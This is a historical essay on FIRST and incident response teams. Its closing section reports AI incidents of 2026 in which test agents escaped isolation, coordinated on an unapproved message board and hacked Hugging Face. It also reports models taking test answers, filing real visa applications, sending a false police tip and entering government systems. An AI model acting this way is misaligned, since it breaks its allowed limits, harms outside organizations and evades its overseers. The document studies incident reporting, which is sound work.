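Those rules, FIRST's *Operational Framework* (1992), list the same eleven teams as the "initial members". Parts of the text probably date from 1990. The list still includes the Defense Communications Agency, for example, which appears under its new name, the Defense Information Systems Agency, in NIST's list of March 1993.

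The association therefore dates from 1990. Its name, rules and size changed afterwards, but the founding teams did not dissolve it and start another. NIST caused some of the confusion with the headline of its press release, *Response Group Formed to Handle International Computer and Network Security Problems* (1993). The group had by then existed for more than two years. The release does not mention the CERT-System, but it does say that membership had grown from "11 original teams".

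### The eleven founding teams

| Sponsor | Teams |
|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Air Force, Army, Navy, and the Defense Communications Agency's team for the Defense Data Network |
| NASA | Ames Research Center, Goddard Space Flight Center, SPAN |
| Department of Energy | CIAC |
| Department of Commerce | NIST's Computer Security Resource and Response Center |
| DARPA, through the Software Engineering Institute | CERT/CC |
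| French part of SPAN | SPAN-France |

DARPA belongs to the Department of Defense, so the department was paying for five of the eleven teams. Many of the organizations had dealt with the worms of 1988 and 1989. Peter Yee, who had sent the first warning of the Morris worm from Ames, was the Ames team's press contact in 1993.

The sources differ slightly on the role of private firms. Slayton and Clarke, who cite the institute's history, count nine US government agencies, CERT/CC and the French group. Pethia and van Wyk wrote that the participants were "eleven groups funded by U.S. government agencies and several private firms". This could mean that firms helped to pay for the eleven groups, or that several firms took part alongside them. The second reading is likelier because none of the eleven was a company's team. The firms probably took part without being founding members, much as IBM and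 AT&T had attended the 1989 workshop. FIRST later called such participants liaisons, and three American companies had that status in 1993.

DARPA announced in December 1988 that NIST and the NSA's National Computer Security Center would together coordinate the new teams, but of the two, only NIST became a founding member. The founding members also included no vendors and no teams that universities had set up for their own campuses.

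### How several teams were to handle one incident

Pethia and van Wyk described how the CERT-System should divide the work in an emergency. A team that specialized in the technology under attack would analyze the problem and coordinate the search for a solution. The teams that served particular groups of users would collect information from those users and tell them what to do. For a worm that attacked Digital's VMS systems at NASA and the Department of Energy, the plan implied roughly these steps:

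1. Site managers report the worm to their own teams, at NASA or at CIAC.
2. Those teams pass their copies of the worm and their observations to a team that specializes in VMS.
3. The VMS team compares the copies, works out what the worm does, and looks for a repair with Digital.
4. It drafts an advisory and lets the other teams check it. CERT/CC already showed some of its draft advisories to other members.
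5. Each team sends the advice to its own users, in a form that suits their rules and their machines.

Under this plan, one team would have compared the different copies of the WANK worm before anyone told site managers which file name to block. The user teams would still have had to find out which of their users had affected machines.

In November 1990, however, the CERT-System lacked most of the technology teams that the plan required. Pethia and van Wyk described CERT/CC as serving both kinds of constituency, since it served the Internet research community and specialized in Unix. The other ten founding teams each worked for an agency or a network. If another VMS worm had appeared that winter, the members would again have had to find an engineer who happened to know VMS, though they would have known whom to ask. Their paper also gave no rule for choosing which team would lead if two had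 a claim.

Pethia and van Wyk expected the teams to spend their quieter months sharing tools and techniques and campaigning for better security. Some of this was happening by 1991. Schultz of CIAC and van Wyk of CERT/CC commented on drafts of Wack's NIST guide. In it, Wack advised agencies that a response team could be as small as three people and told new teams how to contact FIRST. In 1996 Pethia told the Senate that members worked together on incidents that crossed their boundaries and passed on one another's alerts when these concerned their own users.

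### Why the teams changed the name

According to Slayton and Clarke, who interviewed van Wyk, the old name suggested an organization centered on the American CERT/CC. His paper with Pethia, for example, defined CERT as hundreds of volunteers together with the staff of CERT/CC and of all the other teams in the CERT-System. By that definition, the staff of the Air Force's team belonged to an organization that DARPA had started in Pittsburgh. Only three of the eleven founding teams had "CERT" in their names.

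Many people in the field also expected several CERT systems, each covering a country or region. The American association would then have been one of several equals, and its name would have mattered less abroad. But European teams were soon joining it too, and "forum" described a place where teams could meet without implying that one of them was in charge.

The new name alone did not make the association less American. CERT/CC still organized the annual workshop in 1991, and NIST ran the secretariat. By March 1993 Steinauer, who led NIST's part in FIRST, also chaired the steering committee, so one person was both the secretariat's contact and the head of the committee that had appointed the secretariat.

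### The Operational Framework of September 1992

Under its nine pages of rules, FIRST's main purpose is to provide a forum where organizations can share current information, solve common problems and plan for the future. Its goals include warning of "potential threats" and helping with attacks in progress. The definition of an incident covers events with potentially harmful effects, so a member could bring a case to the forum before anyone suffered damage.

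FIRST had two kinds of participants. Members were response teams, each with a defined constituency. Liaisons were people or organizations that did not run a response team but had a legitimate interest in the work and something to contribute. New participants needed a nomination from an existing member, then approval from two-thirds of the whole steering committee.

Each member team had one vote at the annual general meeting, whatever its size. This favored sponsors with several teams, such as NASA, which began with three of the eleven votes. The meeting's main business was to elect the steering committee, which set general policy.

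The first steering committee had one person from each of the eleven founding teams. Six were to serve until the first general meeting and the other five, chosen at random, until the second. After the first meeting the committee would have ten seats, with five up for election each year, so the founders would keep half the seats until the second. Candidates needed a petition from at least six members, which was a majority of the original teams but less than a third of the membership by March 1993.

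Six members made a quorum, and an ordinary question needed the agreement of two-thirds of those present, so four votes could settle it. Admitting or expelling a participant took seven votes out of ten. The founders thus made it harder to change the group's membership than to change most of its policies, which makes sense because members would be telling one another about unfixed security holes.

The secretariat organized meetings, kept a profile of each team, distributed administrative messages and advised groups that wanted to join. It had no duty to take reports of incidents or to direct a response. In 1988, Scherlis and Squires had wanted a group of generals and admirals to give their Action Team authority, but FIRST had nothing of the kind. It was "not an official organization or legal entity", and the people who took part remained employees of their own organizations. The rules left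 most decisions to the teams:

| Matter | Common rule | Left to each team |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The committee or secretariat could accept outside funds | Paying for its own participation |
| Users | Each team had to describe its constituency | Whom to serve |
| Communications | The committee set the facilities that members needed | Providing those facilities |
| Incidents | None | How to investigate and repair |
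| Information | Members had to protect it and obey the sender's limits | What to share, and with whom |
| Press | Nobody could speak for FIRST without the committee's permission | How to deal with reporters about its own work |

The strictest rule covered the sharing of information. The team that first supplied a piece of information decided how widely others could share it, and nobody else could relax that limit. If the sender gave no instructions, the recipients could not pass it on at all. Suppose CIAC sent CERT/CC a report of a hole in Sun's software and marked it for response teams only. CERT/CC could not forward the report to a university until CIAC agreed, even if intruders were attacking the university through that hole. If CIAC had forgotten to mark the report, CERT/CC could not forward it to another response team either.

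The rule could slow teams down in an emergency. But without it, CIAC might not have sent the report at all, because it could not have known who would see it next. The rule let a team share an unfinished analysis or details of an embarrassing incident and still control who else saw them. After vendors joined, it also let members keep a report about one company's product from that company's competitors.

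No rule required members to share any particular information. Teams were to send notices to FIRST before publishing them "where possible and appropriate", and each team's first duty was to its own constituents. Spafford complained in 1994 that CERT/CC had sometimes failed to share information even with other response teams, but the rules mostly allowed this. The only penalty was expulsion, for lack of cooperation or failure to contribute. Two members had to propose it in writing, and the accused member could respond before the committee voted. Expulsion was a severe penalty for withholding a single report, and expelling a team like CERT/CC would have deprived the other members of everything else it knew.

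The members still had a practical reason to share, because a team that never offered anything could expect little in return. That reason is strongest in a small group whose members deal with one another repeatedly. According to Communications of the ACM, CERT's founders had foreseen the need for an organization to coordinate the teams. The teams did the coordinating themselves, though FIRST could bring them together.

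### The announcement of March 1993

NIST's press release listed 21 member teams and five liaisons. Two of the founding teams, the Army's and NASA's own team for SPAN, no longer appeared, so twelve of the 21 were new. Most of the new teams came from outside the US government:

| Kind of team | November 1990 | March 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| US government agencies | 9 | 8 |
| CERT/CC | 1 | 1 |
| US companies | 0 | 6 |
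| Other US universities | 0 | 1 |
| Outside the United States | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 21 |

Participation had begun to broaden at least a year before the announcement. *Establishing a Computer Security Incident Response Capability*, a NIST Computer Systems Laboratory Bulletin from February 1992, described industry and academia as participants alongside several agencies.

The six companies were Digital, Sun, Unisys, Motorola, Sprint and TRW. Neither Digital nor Sun was on the attendance list of the post-mortem meeting on the Morris worm. Their joining filled part of a gap in the 1990 plan, because NIST explained that a vendor's team dealt mainly with the vendor's own operating systems. If another VMS worm appeared, the members could now turn to Digital's response team. IBM was still not listed as a member or a liaison, although Pethia and van Wyk had used its mainframe customers as their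 example of a technology constituency.

The university on the list was Purdue, where Spafford worked. Sprint's contact was Pat Sisson, probably the person who co-wrote the account of the Christmas worm. Some of the old boy network had thus moved into official response teams, and members could reach them through an organization as well as through friends.

### Language, time zones and the official story

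Ten of FIRST's eleven founding teams were American, as were 16 of its 21 teams in March 1993. The other five came from Britain, France, the Netherlands, Denmark and Germany. NIST announced that organizations in "North America and Europe" were joining forces, but the list had no team from Canada, whose officials had attended the workshops from the start. This membership does not fit well with FIRST's own explanation of its founding, that teams had to overcome differences of language, time zone and standards. *FIRST* (Houle, 2007), a presentation by a member of CERT/CC, repeats that explanation.

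The 1992 rules covered language in one sentence, which required members to conduct all business in English. They contained nothing about international standards or time zones, although time zones had hindered the response to the Christmas worm. A team on duty in Europe would have helped, but FIRST could only encourage others to create one.

The founders usually gave other reasons. Pethia and van Wyk emphasized differences in rules and culture, which can exist inside one country. In 1993 Steinauer spoke of rapid communication within each constituency and between teams. Both reasons fit the founding members, most of whom spoke the same language and worked for different parts of the same government.

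The founders wanted foreign teams mainly because intruders crossed borders, but they had few to invite. Pethia and van Wyk called computer emergency response "an international problem" in the subtitle of their paper. They cited Stoll's intruder in Hannover and three intruders whom the Australian police had arrested after a two-year investigation with American help.

The first foreign teams often joined through existing ties with American networks. According to the Software Engineering Institute's history, French users of SPAN saw the need for a team earlier than other Europeans because their network was traditionally part of NASA's. In 1991, two hackers in Denmark tried to enter NASA computers, and NASA contacted both CERT/CC and the Danish computing center that ran the network. The center identified the hackers with help from CERT/CC and the Danish police. NORDUnet's response team formed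 that summer and belonged to FIRST by the time of the announcement.

The Dutch team had more local origins. SURFnet, the Dutch research network, had a team at work in 1992. That year a working group of the European research networks concluded that each national network would benefit from a response team, but Slayton and Clarke say that the Dutch team's founders acted largely independently of this recommendation. Two SURFnet employees staffed the team, and specialists at Dutch universities supplied more expertise and helped cover nights and weekends. Australia, the suspected source of the WANK worm, had no member in March 1993, the month its national team began work.

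## Which conditions the founding depended on

Six circumstances of 1988 to 1990 may have helped response teams to organize:

- a shock, meaning an incident that so many people notice that officials act on it quickly
- few actors, so that the people involved can know one another
- a shared technical culture, in which people use the same systems and can judge one another's work
- a public sponsor outside the rivalry, which pays for a team and does not compete with those who report to it
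- a fix that can be shared, so that a repair made at one site also works at others
- a low cost of disclosure, so that a site loses little by admitting an incident

All six conditions were present to some degree when DARPA opened CERT/CC, but this does not make any of them a cause. A better test is whether teams also formed where one condition was missing, as several did after 1990.

### Teams founded after 1990

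The Australian team began without the government's support. AusCERT's *Forming an Incident Response Team* (1995) traces it to 1992, when break-ins on Australia's academic network rose sharply. One group of intruders used three universities in and around Brisbane to attack computers overseas. Slayton and Clarke point out that NASA subsidized Australia's Internet connection, so the universities could have lost research money if the attacks had continued. Staff at the three universities worked together until the intruders were arrested, and then asked the federal government to pay for a response team.

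Late in 1992 the government refused to pay for the team, so the universities decided to pay for it themselves. They spent February getting it ready and opened it on 8 March 1993 with crude tools for tracking incidents. The team had no authority over anyone, and its founders had trouble convincing other universities that they needed it. The founders considered it accepted only when most directors of the country's university computer centers were contributing money. In April 1994 the team began working under a contract with the academic network.

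In Europe, the research networks took the lead. SURFnet in the Netherlands could start quickly because its team was an internal project. The German research network, DFN, had to invite bids for its team, which delayed the opening until the first working day of 1993.

Japan and Korea formed similar response teams in opposite ways. Japanese network engineers formed a security working group in 1992, and in 1996 its leaders helped turn it into a nonprofit organization with money from the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. The Korean government created an information security agency in 1996 under a law meant to promote economic growth through the Internet, and the agency included a response team for all Korean sites.

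| Team | Began | What led to it | Who set it up | Connection with CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORDUnet | 1991 | Two hackers in Denmark tried to enter NASA computers | Research network | Helped to identify the hackers |
| CERT-NL, Netherlands | 1992 | Growth of the network and its security problems | Research network | Gave help that a founder called "extremely helpful" |
| DFN-CERT, Germany | January 1993 | A European working group favored national teams | Research network, after inviting bids | Vouched for the team when it joined FIRST |
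| AusCERT, Australia | March 1993 | Intruders at three universities | The three universities | Gave advice before the team opened |
| JPCERT/CC, Japan | 1996 | A working group begun in 1992 | Network engineers, with a ministry's money | Served as the model |
| CERTCC-KR, Korea | 1996 | A law to promote use of the Internet | Government agency | Served as the model |

If even one of these teams formed without a given condition, response teams in general do not require it. But every team in the table could copy an existing team, which DARPA could not do in 1988. The Australians, for example, exchanged many messages with Pittsburgh and held a conference call with CERT/CC's staff about the problems they would face. So a team that opened without a shock in 1996 does not prove that the first center could have opened without one in 1988.

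The six cases are not independent either. CERT/CC had a practical reason to help foreign teams, since hackers abroad were attacking American networks, and two of its managers, Barbara Fraser and Moira West-Brown, did much of this work. Founders of the Dutch, German and Australian teams met Fraser at an engineering conference in Amsterdam in July 1993. The Software Engineering Institute describes the same pattern among FIRST's members, with teams sponsoring new teams that later sponsored others. If all six succeeded, it may have been because of CERT/CC's help more than anything in their own countries.

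Failed attempts are also hard to find. The institute's growth table shows only five teams for 1990 because it leaves out the six founding members of FIRST that were no longer active in 2003. A network that wanted a team and gave up would probably not appear in any list. The cases can therefore show that some conditions were not necessary, but not how much each condition helped.

### A shock

DARPA had a design for a coordination team six days after the worm and announced a center within five weeks. Earlier incidents had produced nothing comparable, although the idea of a response team was not new. Stoll had published his proposal for a clearinghouse in May 1988, and according to the Software Engineering Institute, people had discussed such teams long before that. The institute says nobody funded them because awareness was lacking.

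DARPA also had experience, since it had dealt with the virus hoax in May. The main change in November was visible damage. Few of the sites that Stoll's intruder attacked had noticed him, whereas the worm stopped machines across the country in one night.

Who wrote the proposal, and to whom, also mattered. Stoll wrote for the readers of a journal, while Scherlis and Squires wrote to the director of their own agency, which could pay for what they proposed. The worm made it easier for him to agree, but without their proposal it might have led only to meetings and reports. The worm also prompted a plan for a national center, which was probably never created.

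Later teams formed after much smaller incidents. The intruders in Denmark and Brisbane attacked computers that mattered to NASA but did not disable a national network. In Mexico, a break-in at a supercomputer facility in 1993 led to a small team that helped system administrators. A minor incident could be enough to prompt a new team if it worried an organization with money or influence.

Some teams formed without any particular emergency. Brazil's Internet Steering Committee published a proposal for a coordination center in August 1996, and its security office opened ten months later. Histories of the Japanese and Korean teams do not attribute their founding to a single attack either. In *Establishing a CSIRC*, NIST's 1991 guide for American agencies, Wack urged them to build a response capability before they suffered a serious incident. This advice was easier to follow after 1988, because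 agencies could point to the worm as a warning and to CERT/CC as an example.

The first center probably needed a shock to get started, since earlier proposals had long gone unfunded. The teams that copied it did not need one.

### Few actors

In 1990 the founders of the CERT-System had to reach agreement among eleven teams, ten of them American and nine of them part of one government. Many of their staff had met at the workshops. By September 1996 this had changed considerably, according to figures that Slayton and Clarke compiled from archived membership lists:

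| | November 1990 | March 1993 | September 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 | 21 | 59 |
| From the United States | 10 | 16 | 42 |
| Commercial teams | 0 | 6 | 23 |
| Possible pairs of teams | 55 | 210 | 1,711 |

The membership was still 71 percent American. Thirteen teams came from Europe, two from Australia, and one each from Israel and Mexico. Commercial teams had become the largest group, at 39 percent, ahead of civilian government at 27 percent and education and research at 25 percent. Most of the remaining teams were military.

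In July 1996, at its annual meeting in Santa Clara, California, FIRST set up a task force on its future, with seven members from the United States, three from Europe and one from Mexico. The task force expected commercial use of the Internet to bring in many people who knew little about security. It also expected demand for help to outgrow what governments and universities could provide, leaving companies and consultants to sell the rest. In its April 1997 progress report, the task force called cooperation the most important outside support any response team needed, because an incident almost always involved the users of more than one team.

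The task force's members doubted that cooperation would remain easy. They wrote that FIRST had begun as a small group whose teams trusted one another, and that maintaining trust in "a relatively open organization" would be "a major challenge". Commercial teams might compete with one another or have contracts that forbade them to discuss their customers.

FIRST's 1992 rules required an existing member to nominate each new one. Fraser vouched for the German team soon after meeting one of its founders. Nomination let trust spread through personal acquaintance, but it favored teams that could travel to meetings. The Japanese and Korean teams were active in FIRST's meetings before they joined in 1998, and FIRST did not hold an annual meeting in the eastern hemisphere until 1999.

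Members also held smaller technical meetings closed to the public. Van Wyk, who organized the first of them, recalled that people spoke more openly there and usually went out to a restaurant together afterwards. Most attendees worked nearby, so these meetings built trust within regions more than across the association.

FIRST held together as it grew, and by September 2003 it had 151 members, but growth slowed some kinds of cooperation. When the Melissa virus spread around the world in March 1999, FIRST needed almost four days to collect reports from its members and summarize what was happening. A year later the European teams agreed on a separate service, the Trusted Introducer, that would check whether a team followed good practice. By the end of 2001 the service had listed 55 teams but accredited only eight, partly because checking took time and teams had to pay for it.

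Some Europeans had concluded that large groups could not have the same level of trust as small ones. Andrew Cormack, who led the British academic team, wondered whether trust would "not scale" beyond a region. Schmidt (2014), in *Secrecy versus Openness*, studied the responses to two later attacks and found a similar limit. After an early period of openness, the people who handled Internet security had settled on a way of collaborating that resembled open-source software development but was much less open.

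The small number of teams in 1990 probably made it easier to agree on rules for sharing unfinished work. The association could then grow, as long as somebody introduced the newcomers and they accepted those rules.

### A shared technical culture

The programmers who stopped the worm shared a culture built on daily work with Berkeley Unix. Most of CERT/CC's first staff came from outside that culture, but the center could operate by relying on procedures and outside experts.

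Slayton and Clarke found that CERT/CC's staff nevertheless formed close personal ties with other teams. Don Stikvoort, a founder of the Dutch team, came to regard West-Brown as a good friend, and he and a German colleague helped CERT/CC adapt its training materials for other countries. These friendships followed the work, whereas the programmers in 1988 already knew one another.

Differences in culture were also a reason to create more teams. Pethia and van Wyk had argued that no single team could serve communities with different rules and habits. If the Energy Department, NASA and the universities had all worked the same way, one center might have satisfied them, and there would have been less need for an association.

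The teams still needed some common practices. The Australians and CERT/CC had to agree even on a date format, since 1/8/94 could mean 1 August or 8 January. In 1995 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the Internet's technical standards, began to write down what a response team should tell others about itself. Under its recommendations, which appeared in June 1998, a team should publish whom it served, where its authority came from, which incidents it handled and how others could communicate with it securely. Teams that had never met could then learn much of what the teams that founded FIRST in 1990 had learned about one another at workshops.

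EuroCERT, a center that opened in 1997 to coordinate Europe's response teams, shows that a common background was not enough either. Most of the teams it was meant to help served research networks and did similar work, but they could not agree on what it should do. Some wanted it to pass messages between teams, while others expected it to handle incidents. It closed in September 1999, and the teams went on to cooperate through volunteer working groups.

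A shared technical culture was most useful during the Morris worm outbreak, when strangers had a few hours to decide whose patch to install. An organization with more time could replace much of that culture with written procedures and a clear division of work.

### A public sponsor outside the rivalry

DARPA paid for CERT/CC before the center had done anything to earn its users' support. DARPA had no operating system to sell and, unlike the planners of the national center, could act without another department's agreement. Both plans followed the same worm and involved many of the same people, so the difference in sponsors probably explains much of why DARPA's plan went further.

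The Australian team also relied on sponsorship, although the national government refused to pay for it. The three universities acted as its sponsor until others saw enough value in the team to contribute. They were public bodies themselves and were not trying to sell security services to one another. The team also received free advice from CERT/CC, and so had indirect help from DARPA.

The Australian government's refusal had lasting consequences. Smith and Ingram, who studied the team's history, argue that the government then invested too little in civilian organizations and depended too heavily on military and intelligence agencies. The government's own civilian team, created in 2005, had one technical employee and one policy adviser. A response team could start without the government, but building a national system without it was harder.

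FIRST itself also depended on public money, although its rules required members to pay for their own participation. NIST ran the secretariat, and CERT/CC hosted the first five annual conferences. Companies such as Digital and Sun funded their own teams, but those teams joined a forum that public agencies had already organized.

Public funding did not guarantee that response teams would see a sponsor as neutral. In 1994 a study for the European research networks recommended a strong central team on CERT/CC's model. It had little effect, because the existing teams thought a central body would compete with them and somebody would have to fund it. EuroCERT later received money from the networks' association and met the same complaint. According to the Software Engineering Institute's history, Europe was perhaps lucky to keep its smaller teams, which were closer to their users and knew their languages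 and laws.

The teams seem to have needed funders who would cover their early costs without taking over their work. DARPA did this for the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh, and universities and research networks did it for teams elsewhere.

### A fix that can be shared

The infected machines all ran software derived from Berkeley Unix, so managers elsewhere could use Berkeley's fixes to sendmail and fingerd instead of working out their own.

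The lack of a coordinator was more obvious because a remedy existed. According to the Software Engineering Institute, the worm reinfected many sites that had cleaned their computers but had not received all the corrections. Several groups had also duplicated each other's analysis. FIRST describes the response in its history as "isolated and uncoordinated", with conflicting solutions. A coordination center could address all of these problems without new security technology.

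If each site had needed its own repair, a center would have had less to offer on the first day. It could still have warned people, but without a remedy many managers would have had little choice but to leave the network. The sendmail patch made it easy to explain why a university in Boston should pay attention to what programmers in Berkeley had learned.

This advantage had limits even in 1988, because one repair could require about a dozen vendor patches. GAO listed problems with developing, distributing and installing fixes among the main weaknesses that the worm had exposed.

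The later teams handled many incidents that no patch could end. The universities in Brisbane needed to find people who moved from one network to another, and had to share information about particular intruders and computers. Experience with earlier incidents did not much reduce the work each new one took. The Australian team estimated that one full-time technician could comfortably take on one new incident a day while 20 others remained open. A patch could protect another thousand machines with little extra work by the person who wrote it.

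Response teams formed without a patch that all sites could use, but they still needed information that was useful at more than one site. A warning about stolen passwords or the address of an attacking computer could be enough.

### A low cost of disclosure

Universities and government laboratories had less to lose by admitting an infection in November 1988 than a bank would have. They did not compete for customers on the safety of their computers, and the worm had struck so many sites that an infection did not suggest unusual carelessness. At the meeting near Baltimore, researchers told one another what had gone wrong on their machines. Some sites also reported their losses to GAO.

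Sharing information carried a small risk, so CERT/CC withheld victims' names and FIRST let the sender of a report decide who else could see it. FIRST's rules also gave members no right to information that another member had received under a non-disclosure agreement. A company could therefore join without promising to reveal what it had agreed to keep secret.

Response teams also found ways to make disclosure easier for sites. The Australians recommended asking for permission before an incident, so that a team could pass on the name of an affected computer without waiting for a reply from another time zone. AusCERT reported that many sites did not mind sharing such details with those who needed them. Giving permission in advance probably also felt less risky to a manager than deciding the morning after a break-in.

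Companies had more to fear from sharing what they knew. IT World Canada's *Finishing FIRST* names legal liability and loss of reputation as reasons why people who know of a threat may not tell others. Companies still formed teams and joined FIRST, and by September 1996 they held 23 of its 59 places. Vendors had a particular reason to join, because other teams would find flaws in their products either way.

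The task force's worry about commercial teams seems to have faded over the following years. Slayton and Clarke write that many early leaders moved from universities and government to private firms. Stikvoort left the Dutch academic team in 1998 to start a consulting company, and Klaus-Peter Kossakowski of the German team moved to a private firm around the same time. So people at the new companies often knew the members who might have distrusted them.

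It is harder to tell how much the commercial teams shared once they had joined, because the membership lists record only which teams belonged.

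## AI incidents of 2026 and the proposals for sharing them

The Software Engineering Institute, which hosts CERT/CC, announced the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) on 28 November 2023. The team would analyze and respond to attacks on AI systems and look for ways to fix the weaknesses behind them. Anyone could report such a weakness through the web form that CERT/CC already used for ordinary software. Infosecurity Magazine calls AISIRT the first team of its kind and reports that the team had begun part of its work in August and was fully operational by October.

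The institute described a broad remit, from consumer services to critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine described a narrower focus on AI systems that defense and national security organizations use. The narrower description is probably closer to the team's daily work, since the Department of Defense sponsors the institute.

Two of the team's leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, told a security conference in 2024 what they had learned in its first six months. They had found that weaknesses in AI systems were also cybersecurity weaknesses, so the existing procedures for handling them were a good start. But the complexity of AI systems made reports harder to sort and problems harder to diagnose, and there were no good tools yet for finding the weaknesses. McIlvenny expected at least 20 percent of the team's structure to change.

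McIlvenny and Touhill justified the team by citing a rise in attacks that used AI and attacks on AI systems. Both kinds have a human attacker, but in the best-known incidents of 2026, an agent (an AI system that acts on computers with little supervision) entered systems that nobody had told it to enter.

Other groups had also worked on reporting before that summer. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a standard form for flaws in AI models and a central organization to sort the reports and pass them on. A flaw in one company's model often exists in other companies' models too. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen companies could spend a day or more filling in their forms. On 14 May 2026, more than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on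 managing AI incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they discussed common formats for reports and the difficulty of reproducing an incident when an AI system may act differently under similar conditions.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had discovered that its agents were involved. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates that discovery to 20 July. OpenAI told the public the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

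On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

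Earlier that month, SiliconANGLE had reported that two models took test answers from Hugging Face's servers. The numbers are compatible, because a company can run many agents on one model at once. But METR thought the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked rather than steal the answers.

OpenAI's models hacked several organizations, including Hugging Face, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from GovAI, which researches AI governance, says the outside investigations were voluntary and limited in scope, and left important questions open.

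### Other incidents and late disclosures

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside organizations during evaluations. SiliconANGLE reports that a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. Meta and Google also said their AI had hacked other organizations, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organizations, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

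Some incidents involved no break-in. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two that Anthropic disclosed in October. In the first, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. In the second, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July.

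Anthropic discovered the false tip in late September and told the police in early October. In Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, a government agency, and three other systems in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not notify the Australian government until mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report by The Guardian. A deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened the Australian delay but done little in Philadelphia, where most of the time passed before Anthropic knew of the incident.

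Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company that specializes in AI, collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12 percent gave the exact model and version. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach ten days after the attack began, much faster than the median, although Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

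Manifold could count only incidents that had become public, so its figures don't show how many remain private. Companies disclosed some of the breakouts only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

### Legal duties and existing channels

By early December 2026, AI companies could already report incidents in several places, and governments, companies and scientists had proposed more:

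| Channel | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Who sees the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | EU and national authorities | Operating; required by law |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | State officials; the public gets anonymous summaries | Operating; required by law |
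| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, to one another | None announced | Members | Operating; voluntary |
| US key practices | Organizations that train or test agents, to NIST and the NSA | Public notice as early as feasible | The agencies, and the public where appropriate | Published in October; voluntary |
| US information-sharing center | Critical industries and government, to one another | Not set | Participants | Planned in 2025 |
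| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Participating organizations, to the exchange | Four business days | The exchange; the public gets a later report | Draft |
| Three-company standards body | Not primarily a reporting scheme | Not set | Not set | Planned |
| Scientists' registry | Developers and testers, to an international body | Not set | Eventually the public | Proposed |
| Singapore's pilot | Interested countries and other parties, to one another | Not set | Participants | Proposed |

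The Hugging Face breach showed the limits of both laws. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the initial report, depending on the harm. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But as GovAI points out, the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

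California officials said the breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The state's law mostly covers deaths, injuries and the risk of catastrophe, and a break-in at a software company can be serious without involving any of these. GovAI recommends extending reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the more serious cases.

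A company that suffers a break-in may have to report it separately under cybersecurity and data protection law. On 21 October the Council of the EU agreed a negotiating position that would give each member state a single entry point for such reports under several laws, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). This would make break-ins easier to report but would not change what AI developers must disclose.

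In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of their most advanced models. They share it privately, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it concerned the incidents of 2026.

The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 called for a wider exchange through an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the center, and critical industries could use it to exchange warnings about AI threats. The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, also runs a public monitor of AI incidents for policymakers. The monitor draws on news reports, so it cannot cover incidents that companies have kept private.

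### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. The alliance began with about two dozen members and had more than 120 by 4 August, when it published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face helped write the plan, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

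Participants would report any case in which an AI system entered another organization's systems without permission or breached confidential information. They would also report an agent that kept probing a live system after its operator had begun to suspect that it had no permission. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive describe the steps a company would take:

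1. Preserve the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its permissions and a record of its actions.
2. Notify affected organizations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours if their data may be exposed.
3. Send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
4. Publish a preliminary account within 30 days, unless security or legal reasons prevent it.
5. Report on the repairs within 90 days.

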